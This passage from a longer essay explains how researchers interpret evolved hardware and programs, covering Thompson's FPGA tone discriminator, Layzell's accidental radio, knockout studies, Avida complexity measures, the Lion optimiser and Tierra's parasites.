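The next step was to apply single pulses. A 1 kHz square wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time, and a 10 kHz wave for 50. A single short pulse switched the output from low to high, and further short pulses left it high. A single long pulse switched it back. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on each side of a pulse was enough. So the circuit measures the length of each pulse, although the evaluator had presented only continuous tones.

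| Moment | Parts A and B | Part C and the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The input goes high | Settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds | The output doesn't change |
| The rest of the pulse, up to 500 microseconds | Static | Static |
| The input goes low | The loops are free again and A starts to oscillate | May oscillate briefly |
| 200 nanoseconds later | May still be oscillating | Steady high after a short pulse, steady low after a long one |

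In the second row, none of the circuit's signals change for nearly the whole pulse, so nothing could be measuring time in the usual way. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output depends on how long the pulse lasted.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an external pin one at a time. This sometimes broke the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and none showed activity during a pulse. Finally, they designed a two-cell detector for glitches too short to see from outside, which found none in any feedback loop.

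They then tried to reproduce the circuit by simulating it with many different delays and stray capacitances, and by rebuilding it from separate chips with similar relative delays. Neither version could discriminate between the tones, so the timing must have depended on something specific to the original chip. Both versions did become static during the pulse, as the logic diagram predicted, which supported the account of the static state.

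Thompson and Layzell also examined the first ancestor in the evolutionary record that responded to frequency. Its output was low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, so the ability to discriminate first appeared without any change in the logic. The mutations between them changed details such as the source of an input that a cell's function didn't use.

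### The explained parts and the missing one

The final circuit still has two modes of oscillation, but they are inside part A. When the input goes low, A starts from a state that depends on the length of the pulse, which alters its first 100 nanoseconds of oscillation. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output, which C then maintains while the rest of the circuit oscillates. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated this conversion.

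They also explained the unconnected cells, which adjust the timing of neighbouring signals. The signals from A to B and C have to arrive with the right delays, and all of these cells are next to the paths of those signals or part of them. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells on the chip. This doesn't settle whether the cells act through the power wiring or some other coupling.

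Thompson and Layzell did not determine what stores the length of the pulse. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, including the kind of frequency difference that drove Thompson's simulated oscillator. They also ruled out slow heating of the chip by its own current, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between its two stable states. Their best guess was that a parasitic capacitance, an unintended ability of the chip's structure to hold charge, slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. Bird and Layzell later gave the same explanation in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, qualified with "possibly".

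Thompson and Layzell still thought long-term failure was highly unlikely, because every high half-cycle forces the circuit back into a stable logic state. At 1 kHz this happens a thousand times a second, so odd behaviour in the loops cannot build up over hours. This is a good argument against erratic behaviour from the circuit's own dynamics, but a weaker one against failure from ageing, which might alter the unknown storage effect directly.

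This partial interpretation lets us predict what will happen if someone changes the delay between A and C, but not how the circuit will perform on another chip, because that depends on what the analysis left unexplained. It also only partly supports Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's worry about modularity. The analysis found parts with recognisable jobs, even though Thompson had done nothing to encourage separable parts. But those jobs depend on delays in the wiring between the parts, so a designer couldn't safely reuse part C elsewhere.

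Popular accounts have made the circuit more mysterious than this. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that it used 37 gates, five of them disconnected, and that disabling any of those five destroyed its ability to tell the tones apart, most likely because of "magnetic flux". Thompson counted 32 cells (the higher number may come from adding the five to his 32), and only one of the unconnected cells had a severe effect when clamped. Electromagnetic coupling was one of his two early suggestions, but neither he nor Layzell presented it as the likely answer.

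The circuit worked perfectly over a 10-degree range and declined gradually outside it. A few degrees beyond the range, its output was wrong only a small fraction of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes the circuit as exploiting peculiarities of the particular chip and working only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. That is closer to the truth, but it overstates the circuit's sensitivity to temperature.

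### The evolved radio

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard partly because chips like Thompson's were hard to probe. It is a board of programmable analogue switches that can connect plug-in components in any combination. As Bird and Layzell describe, he used it to evolve oscillators with a target frequency of 25 kHz from ten transistors and no capacitors. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so to get the search started, Layzell also rewarded a large output signal, even if it was only noise.

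Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. These circuits were hard to explain too. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the expected parasitic capacitance didn't oscillate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their output was a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could affect the transistors. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage also rose and stayed high when someone brought a hand close, and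 it fell again if the person was earthed.

The researchers could explain how the radio circuit got its score, but it failed as an oscillator. Thompson's discriminator did what he wanted before anyone could explain how it worked.

Layzell found other circuits that depended on objects in the laboratory. One group worked only with an oscilloscope attached, because the instrument provided a path to 0 volts. When he added a resistor to a simulation to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit also worked, which confirmed the explanation. Thompson and Layzell simulated the discriminator too, but no component they added made the simulated circuit work.

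Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading their circuits made them work again whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the board set its switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell thought setting the switches in that order might create a necessary initial condition, such as a charge.

Although the radio failed as an oscillator, Bird and Layzell considered it only the second device to construct a new kind of sensor for itself. The first was an electrochemical system that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, which grew metal threads in a solution and could be trained in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. They argue that a simulation can't practically do this, because the programmer has to decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect which parts. This seems right for the radio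 at least, since few people simulating an oscillator would think to include nearby computers.

### Repeating the work on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. It had published what the chip's configuration bits meant, but manufacturers mostly kept this information secret for later chips, and this kind of evolution almost stopped for two decades. It became possible again after engineers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

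Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used 96 cells of such a chip, again without a clock. They first checked whether supposedly identical chips still differ. A simple hand-designed oscillator ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz on four such chips, a spread of about 6 per cent.

They then evolved a circuit whose output voltage changed as much as possible between samples, and then a pulse oscillator modelled on another of Thompson's experiments. The best pulse oscillator reached the maximum score, but its pulses were irregular, and repeated measurements missed the target frequency by up to 100 Hz. The evaluator had counted pulses for only one second, which may have been too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

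This circuit depended on its chip even more than Thompson's did. On two other chips of the same model it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at around 30 kHz with a different waveform. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to 0 volts. The circuit recovered as the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start, and by then the chip had nearly returned to its normal temperature. They could not yet explain these effects, and they were still working on a copy of the tone discriminator.

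The group has since released its software as *BitstreamEvolution*, which is documented as scoring circuits by pulse count, signal variance or a combination of the two. Another open question is how much faster such runs could be, since loading a configuration took Whitley's group about 3.5 seconds.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) reports progress on the replication, with a tone discriminator evolved on the iCE40, and on speed, with a method that loads over 130 times more configurations per second than earlier approaches. Playing five seconds of tones to each of 250,000 candidates would still take two weeks, because faster loading doesn't shorten the tones.

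Their result shows that success at the task didn't depend on the discontinued chip. Repeating Thompson and Layzell's single-pulse test on the new circuit could show whether it also stores the length of a pulse while its logic is static.

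## What can be learned from an evolved program's code?

Thompson and Layzell couldn't find everything their circuit depended on, because some of it was in the silicon. By contrast, an evolved program's output usually depends only on its code and input. Anyone can copy the code, delete a line and run it again, but it is hard to find out which lines matter and what they do together.

### Code that has no effect

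Much evolved code does nothing. Researchers call code that has no effect on the output an intron, and they call the growth of programs through such code bloat. Here is a made-up formula of the sort that genetic programming produces:

if x > x then y × 7, else (x + (y − y)) × 1 + 3

The program's tree has 16 nodes, counting every operation, variable and number. Since x is never greater than itself, the first branch never runs, and we can delete it along with the test. y − y is always 0, and adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the program simplifies to x + 3, which has three nodes.

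We could replace y × 7 with anything, since it never runs. The expression y − y does run, and changing it to y − x would change the output to y + 3. If a mutation turned the test into x > y, y × 7 would start to matter. So a piece of code is an intron only as long as the code around it stays the same.

A computer can apply simplification rules like these automatically, and if each rule is sound, the shorter program behaves exactly like the original. But no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so any set of rules will miss some introns. For example, a program may test whether a key is greater than some number and then, in the branch for "no", test the same thing again. The inner "yes" branch can never run, but a rule that handles one test at a time won't remove it.

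### Knockouts and spare copies

Knockouts need no rules about the programming language, only a way to disable a part and a way to score the result. Their best-known weakness is redundancy. The three-number sorting routine from earlier needed a third comparison to work on all six orders. Suppose evolution had added that comparison twice:

1. Compare the first two numbers, and swap them if they are in the wrong order.
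2. Do the same with the second and third.
3. Do the same with the first two.
4. Do the same with the first two again.

| Steps removed | Orders sorted correctly, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 |
| Step 1 | 4 |
| Step 2 | 2 |
| Step 3 | 6 |
| Step 4 | 6 |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 4 |

Removing one step at a time would make steps 3 and 4 both look useless, but the routine fails when both are removed. Removing pairs of steps would reveal the problem. However, a program with 100 instructions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and there may be more than three redundant copies.

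A faster procedure is to permanently leave out each part whose removal does no harm before testing the next, as Thompson's search did when it clamped cells. Here, removing step 3 would make step 4 essential and leave a working routine of three steps. If step 4 were tested first, it would be removed and step 3 kept. Either way, the final routine doesn't show that the original had a spare step.

The score also hides differences between failures. Removing step 1 lowers the score to 4, and so does removing steps 3 and 4. But without step 1 the routine fails on (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, 1), while without steps 3 and 4 it fails on (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1). We learn much more about what the steps do from these failures than from the score.

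### Knockouts in a chip that people understand

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much knockouts can reveal by trying them on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an accurate simulation possible. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

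Knocking out any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors belong to adders and other general-purpose parts, so it would be wrong to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". A different set of games would probably have singled out different transistors. Recording the chip's activity was just as misleading. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, even though they had no direct role in setting it.

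Knockouts didn't show how the 6502 microprocessor works, even though it is modular and engineers can name each of its modules. So modularity isn't enough for knockouts to show how something works, even if Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen are right that understanding requires it.

Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of tasks. Starting a game uses many of the chip's abilities at once, and they think knockouts would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could have looked for one. An evolved program may not contain anything as recognisable as an adder, but the analyst can at least choose inputs that exercise one ability at a time.

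### Changes that never reach the output

Human-written software also has many parts that can be changed without visible harm. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly copied, deleted or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the programs' tests ran. On average, 36.8 per cent of the altered programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any original program was 21.2 per cent.

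Poor tests probably explain this in some cases. The compiled code of one image-handling program, which had only ten tests, survived 90 per cent of changes. But four small sorting programs still survived about 27 per cent of changes, even though their tests ran every instruction.

Schulte and colleagues also manually examined 35 harmless changes to a bubble sort and found that every version was still correct. Twelve changes only affected the spacing of the printed output, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six added unnecessary computation. Only one was in code that could never run. Finding that a third of random changes to an evolved program do nothing would therefore not by itself show that the program differs from ordinary software.

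Programs that pass the same tests can still differ in important ways. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 variants of each that still passed its existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a withheld test for the bug.

Harmless changes can also cause bloat. Schulte and colleagues took an insertion sort of 175 machine instructions, mutated it at random, and kept only variants that still worked, until the variants were 250 mutations away from the original. The programs grew even though nothing rewarded length. They also became more robust to mutation, perhaps because changes to useless instructions did no harm. But robustness still rose slightly when the researchers rejected any program longer than the original, so bloat can't be the only reason.

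In large evolved trees, a change may affect the code around it without affecting the output. Langdon's *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) attributes this to information loss. A deterministic function can't put out more information than it receives, and many put out less. For example, an OR can hide a change in one of its inputs, just as gates with fixed outputs disabled the feedback loops in Thompson's circuit.

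Suppose a change happens ten levels below the output, and at each level the operation's other input hides it half the time. If these chances are independent, the change will affect the output in about one test in 1,000. A hundred random tests would have only a 9 per cent chance of detecting it.

The loss can also be total, as in subtrees Langdon found that return the same value whatever their inputs, like "x OR NOT x". Such a subtree runs every time and may do a lot of computation, but a knockout deep inside it will not affect the score. It also protects the program during evolution, since mutations inside it usually do no harm.

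### How much information does each position hold?

In an evolving population, mutations have already changed most positions in the genome many times, and selection has removed most of the organisms that were harmed. Positions where the survivors all agree probably matter, while positions where they vary freely probably don't. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, turned this idea into a measure and applied it to digital organisms in Avida:

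C = ℓ − Σ H(i), where H(i) = −Σ p log p

Here ℓ is the length of the genome, H(i) is the entropy of position i, and each p is the share of the population with a particular instruction there. The base of the logarithm is the number of possible instructions, so the entropy ranges from 0, if every organism has the same instruction at that position, to 1, if all the instructions are equally common.

For example, take an alphabet of four letters and a population of four genomes: AAAG, AACG, ACGG and ACTG.

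| Position | Letters found there | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, A, A, A | 0 |
| 2 | A, A, C, C | 0.5 |
| 3 | A, C, G, T | 1 |
| 4 | G, G, G, G | 0 |

The entropies add up to 1.5, so C = 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The genome holds as much information as two and a half fully fixed positions.

Adami and colleagues interpret this as information about the organism's environment. They say the genome of a bacterium that infects the airways holds slightly less than a million positions' worth of information there, and almost none in most other places, where the bacterium can't survive.

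In one Avida run, researchers compared two organisms that lived 203 generations apart, each with 100 instructions. They tried every possible replacement for every instruction and counted how many left the organism working. They then calculated each position's entropy as log₂₈ of the number of workable instructions, using base 28 because the system had 28 possible instructions. Maps of these values showed which positions had become fixed when a new gene appeared, and complexity had risen by about six instructions. An analyst can use the maps to decide which parts of the code to examine, but not to determine what the new gene does.

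The formula treats positions as independent. Suppose half the population has AA at two positions and the other half has CC. The two entropies add up to 1, but the pair has only two possible states, so its true entropy is 0.5 and the formula underestimates the information by half a position. The version based on single replacements also misses redundancy, as knockouts do. If an organism has two copies of a vital routine, damage to either copy is harmless, so neither would count as information. Adami and colleagues corrected for interactions by changing several positions at once, which is practical for simple digital organisms.

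The population also needs time to diversify after a successful mutant takes over, because the mutant's descendants are at first nearly identical and even their useless instructions look fixed. In the Avida run, measured complexity overshot after each such takeover and then fell back. The genomes must also be the same length or be aligned first.

Small populations are another difficulty. Adami and colleagues say that estimating the entropy of whole genomes from their frequencies would involve corrections larger than the entropy itself. In *Overcoming Problems in the Measurement of Biological Complexity*, Cebrian, Alfonseca and Ortega (2010) proposed instead using algorithmic information theory to compare successive generations by how short a description of one can be if the other is known. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) revisits the earlier theory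 behind the measure and points out that the practical calculation rests on an assertion that the average algorithmic complexity of a set of genomes about equals the set's entropy.

### Comparing solutions from separate runs

The organisms in an Avida population are related, so they may share an instruction only because they inherited it. Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too* by comparing programs from separate runs. The task was to find the position of a number, the key, in a sorted list. Checking every element would take too long, because the evolved code could run only log₂ n times for a list of n elements, or seven times for a list of 100.

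The researchers supplied the loop, a variable called INDEX for the answer, two markers (M0 and M1) that started at opposite ends of the list, and an instruction for the midpoint between them. Evolution had to produce the code for each pass through the loop.

In 35 of 50 runs, it found a program that made no errors on random lists of every length from 2 to 5,000. In seven others, the best program failed on a single key, usually the first or last in the list. A few random searches in a long list would probably have missed such a fault.

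Wolfson and colleagues simplified one of the perfect programs by hand from 50 nodes to 14, and it turned out to be binary search:

1. Set INDEX to the midpoint of M0 and M1.
2. If the key is greater than the element at INDEX, move M0 to the midpoint and set INDEX to M1.
3. Otherwise, move M1 to the midpoint.

The instruction to set INDEX to M1 matters only on the last pass, because on earlier passes the next pass immediately overwrites INDEX. Suppose the list is 10, 20, 30, 40, in positions 0 to 3, and the key is 40. On the first pass, the midpoint rounds down to 1, and 40 is greater than 20, so M0 moves to 1. On the second and last pass, the midpoint is 2, and 40 is greater than 30, so the key must be in position 3. But INDEX is still 2, and because midpoints round down, further halving would never reach 3. Setting INDEX to M1, which is 3, gives the right answer.

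We can therefore predict that without this instruction, the program would return 2 instead of 3 when searching for 40, and 0 instead of 1 when searching for 20, but would still find 10 and 30. Working through the four searches confirms this, so the 14-node version supports an interpretation in the sense used here.

The 35 programs had between 17 and 175 nodes even after a computer had applied basic clean-up rules, so simplifying them by hand would be tedious. Wolfson and colleagues reasoned that code that keeps appearing in independent solutions probably does something important, much as biologists assume about genes shared by very different species. But exact copies are rare, so they built a system, G-PEA, to find subtrees that do similar things.

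G-PEA gives every pair of subtrees a distance between 0 and 1, based on what it would take to edit one into the other. It works upwards from the smallest subtrees. For example, one way to compare "if B then X else Y" with Z is to take

½ × distance(X, Z) + ½ × distance(Y, Z)

which assumes that B is true half the time. If X is identical to Z and Y is unrelated to it, the distance is 0.5. The system considers several ways of editing and uses the cheapest. It then forms clusters in which every pair of subtrees is within a distance of 0.3, with at most one subtree from each solution.

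The subtrees in one cluster moved M1 to INDEX if the key was smaller than the current element, which is a standard part of binary search. The subtrees in another left INDEX unchanged if it pointed to the key, and otherwise moved it to the midpoint. This seemed pointless until the researchers noticed that the programs first set INDEX to M1. The code was another solution to the rounding problem. A third cluster contained a confusing 41-node expression and an equivalent one of 20 nodes.

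A person still had to work out what the members of each cluster had in common. G-PEA also ignores the context in which code runs. It treats "set M1 to INDEX" and "set M1 to the midpoint" as completely different, even where INDEX is the midpoint. Two of the subtrees in the second cluster were in code that never ran, so code that recurs may still do nothing in a particular program.

Each cluster contained subtrees from only six or seven of the 35 solutions, but Wolfson and colleagues think this is far too many to be a coincidence, given the size of the subtrees. However, all the runs used the same small set of instructions, which makes some repetition likely. Clustering programs from the failed runs in the same way would help show which patterns are associated with success.

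The researchers also benefited from knowing binary search and having supplied several of its components. The midpoint instruction wasn't essential, though. When they removed it and let evolution build its own arithmetic function, 12 of 50 runs still succeeded, and each had evolved some version of the midpoint.

### Lion, from raw program to theory

Recognising a textbook algorithm is easier than explaining a new one. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used evolution to search for new optimisers, the rules that adjust a neural network's weights during training. The search started from AdamW, a widely used human-designed optimiser. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement, and a program's fitness was the performance of a small network trained with it.

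Chen and colleagues allowed useless statements because a mutation could change only one statement, and they thought larger improvements might need useless intermediate steps. By the end of a search, about 70 per cent of the statements were redundant. Software removed these automatically, but the program they selected still contained some odd code, which they simplified.

| Code in the evolved program | What replaced it | Same behaviour? |
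| --- | --- | --- |
| Store the hyperbolic cosine of the update in a variable | Nothing, because the next step overwrites the variable without reading it | Yes |
| Divide m by the square root of m² | The sign of m | Yes, unless m is 0 |
| Clip the gradient and take its arcsine | Nothing, because the researchers saw no loss of quality | No |
| Average twice, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | One average with constant 0.99 | Approximately |

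The last replacement changes the program more than it seems to, because it involves rounding. Combining the two averages exactly gives a constant of 0.899 × 1.109, or about 0.997, which averages over roughly the last 330 steps of training. Rounding the factors to 0.9 and 1.1 first gives 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100. So the final optimiser, called Lion, is partly a human redesign of the program that evolution found.

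For each weight w, one step of Lion is:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss (the training error) rises, and m is the momentum, a running average of past gradients. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the weight decay λ pulls the weight towards zero. Because of the sign function, u is 1 or −1 (or, rarely, 0), however large or small the gradient is.

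Lion improved the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to 2 per cent, but Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage over AdamW on some large language and image-text tasks. They suggested that the sign function adds noise, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. As evidence, they cited a network that did worse on its training images with Lion than with AdamW but better on new ones, though many other explanations would also fit this result.

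Later the same year, Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues gave a mathematical account of Lion in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization* (2023). They noted that Lion combined parts of several known optimisers but didn't fit any existing category with a theoretical basis. Their main result is that Lion minimises the loss subject to the constraint that every weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ.

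Rearranging the second line of the update shows where the limit comes from:

w ← (1 − ηλ) × w + ηλ × (−u/λ)

If the weights are the coordinates of a point, then −u/λ is a corner of a box that extends from −1/λ to 1/λ along every axis. Each step moves the point a small part of the way towards a corner, so a point inside the box stays inside and a point outside gets pulled in. *LionMuon* (2026) uses this to restate the update as a step of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for optimisation within limits.

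The account lets us predict what changing λ will do. Suppose a single weight w starts at 0 and the loss is (w − 5)². If λ is 0.5, the box ends at 2, so the weight rises to 2 and stays there. If λ is 0.1, the box ends at 10, and the weight rises to about 5 and hovers there, because Lion's steps don't shrink as the gradient does. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a variant called RLion, which uses a smooth arctangent function to avoid the convergence problems that the sign function can cause.

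Staying in the box doesn't guarantee that Lion finds a minimum, and the loss may rise during some steps. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the process runs. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) compares this quantity to the total energy of a physical system, with the loss as potential energy and a term involving the momentum as kinetic energy. Strictly, this argument applies in the limit of very small steps.

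Other analyses cover steps of ordinary size. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) shows that if the weight decay is weak enough for the length of the run, and the weights start well inside the box, they never get more than three quarters of the way to its edge. The box then has no effect, and Lion approaches a point where the gradient is zero at the same rate as plain stochastic gradient descent, a much older method. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) proves that Lion's rate matches a known lower bound for such problems if its settings are adjusted to the length of the run. Neither result explains why Lion sometimes beats AdamW, or why the networks it trains can do better on new images.

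Lizhang Chen, Li and Liu extended the theory from Lion to Muon, another optimiser with good results and little theory, and showed that Muon also limits the size of the weights, but by a different measure. The theory doesn't cover AdamW, the program the search started from. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) explains that AdamW's updates depend on an extra running average that the theory doesn't include, and analyses AdamW with a different proof.

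*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at updates based on the sign function, although its optimiser kept some of Adam's other terms. Two searches are too few to show that the sign function is especially good, but the result is a reason to take it seriously. The new optimiser also omitted Adam's correction for the first steps of training and used a warm-up period of small steps. The paper suggests that these two mechanisms may be redundant with each other. Checking this would require training networks with each mechanism removed alone and with both removed.

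## What can the record of evolution explain?

An evolved program is the last in a long series of slightly different programs. Each was in the computer's memory at some point, so the computer can save every candidate's code, parents, mutations and score during the run. Biologists have no comparable record, because most intermediate forms died out without leaving a trace.

If each organism has only one parent, the record is simple to read. We pick an organism and trace it back, parent by parent, to the first individual. This chain is the line of descent. Many offspring are exact copies of their parents, so we can skip those and list only the steps at which the code changed. We can then run each ancestor again on its own to see what each change did.

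Genetic programming usually recombines two parents, so a program can have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations earlier. Nicholas McPhee and colleagues put ancestry records into a graph database, which stores every program as a node and every parent-child relation as a link. A researcher can then search for all the ancestors of the winning program, or for the individuals that left the most offspring.

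Gabriela Ochoa and colleagues developed search trajectory networks, which show how runs move through the space of possible solutions. Each node is a place in that space, typically the best candidate at some point in a run, and a link shows that a run moved directly from one place to the next. Drawing many runs on the same network shows where they meet and where they get stuck. The networks leave out parentage, and the best candidate in one generation may be unrelated to the best in the generation before, so a path through the network isn't necessarily a line of descent.

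### How EQU evolved in Avida

Richard Lenski, a microbial ecologist at Michigan State University, experimented on bacteria before he began using digital organisms. O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, describes how Lenski first used them to re-examine a bacterial study of how mutations interact, and got matching results. Also in 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to follow the evolution of a complicated ability from beginning to end in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*.

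They started each of 50 populations with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the organism and 35 did nothing. The researchers rewarded organisms for performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operation. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build the other functions out of nands.

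| Function | Fewest nands needed | Reward: processing speed multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", gives a 1 wherever its two inputs have the same digit. For 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. An organism gets no reward if any of the answer's 32 digits is wrong, and it can get each reward only once. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as much processing time as an equally long organism that performs none.

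EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. In one of these, Lenski and colleagues traced the line of descent of the organism that was most common at the end. This line had 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent, and may have survived only because a useful mutation soon followed in the same lineage.

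Two of them, however, cut fitness by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the line repaired the damage. The other came at step 110 and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, but the next step produced EQU.

Losing NAND halved the organism's processing speed. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied the speed by 32, but destroyed AND, which divided it by 4. If copying efficiency stayed the same, we estimate that the two steps together made the organism roughly four times as fast.

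The harmful mutation might have come right before such a good one only by chance. To check, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the organism lost that ability. So EQU depended in part on the mutation that broke NAND.

They then replaced each of this organism's 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. Replacing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU. Evolution could assemble these instructions before they produced EQU because many had other uses. Simpler functions also needed 22 of the 35, and a few came from the ancestor's copying code. The finished code alone would not show that all but one of the 27 that had evolved since the ancestor were present before anything in the lineage could perform EQU.

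In an organism from another population, only 17 single knockouts destroyed EQU, although the shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions. The organism had some redundant code, so the knockout count understated how many instructions it used for EQU.

The other populations took different routes. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, depending on the population. Each of the simpler functions was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 organisms that first performed EQU. In 20 of the 23, the mutation that produced EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward.

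### Which steps were necessary?

A line of descent shows what happened in one run, but not what would have happened otherwise. Lenski and colleagues investigated that by evolving new populations with no reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. They evolved ten populations under each of the 36 possible sets of rewards. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, including at least one under every set.

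That is 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function earned a reward. Lenski and colleagues describe this as only slightly less, and the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But with only 50 populations in the original group, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

When EQU was the only function rewarded, it didn't evolve in any of 50 populations, even though these populations tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. EQU seems to need some useful simpler functions to build on, but not any particular one.

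It is less clear whether evolution needed the harmful mutations. Reversing the one at step 110 showed that EQU depended on it in that organism, but without it the population might have reached EQU some other way. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, and reversing that step destroyed EQU in three of those five.

In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested whether harmful mutations can help evolution by comparing ordinary populations of digital organisms with populations in which the software disallowed such mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations led to improvements that were otherwise out of reach. Covert writes that these events are extremely rare, but that evolution may stall for a very long time without them. He adds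 that no one can predict which harmful mutation will prove useful.

This may not be true of every evolving system, since allowing small losses of fitness made no dramatic difference to Wolfram's cellular automata.

### Tierra's parasites

Sometimes reading the evolved code is more useful than tracing its ancestry. Tierra saved the genotypes that became common, and Ray noticed that some were only 45 instructions long, though the ancestor had 80. When he read their code, he found they measured themselves and requested memory as the ancestor did, but had no copying routine.

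The short organisms lacked a copying routine and reproduced by using a neighbour's. A jump to the missing routine led to the same routine in a nearby organism, which then copied the short organism because the processor still held the short organism's address and length. Ray called these organisms parasites. He tested this explanation by growing them with and without the ancestor, and they could reproduce only with it.

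A single flipped bit can cause the ancestor to produce parasites. The marker at the start of its copying routine differs by one digit from the marker at the organism's end. If a mutation makes the two identical, the organism treats the start of the copying routine as its own end, measures its length as 45 instructions, and leaves the routine out of its offspring.

Ray also found organisms that exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, they captured its processor and used it to copy themselves. A list of parents and offspring would have shown that short organisms descended from long ones, but not that the short ones depended on their neighbours.

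### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether self-copying programs could arise without anyone writing the first one. Their main system, BFF, has no fitness function and starts with a soup of 131,072 random 64-byte strings. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs up strings, joins each pair end to end, runs it as a program, and separates the two halves. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, but some of these copy bytes, so the strings can overwrite themselves and each other.

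In 40 per cent of the runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. To find out where these programs came from, the researchers borrowed the idea of radioactive tracers from biology and gave each of the roughly 8 million bytes a tag that recorded when and where it had entered the soup. When a program copied a byte, the tag went with it and replaced the tag of the byte it overwrote.

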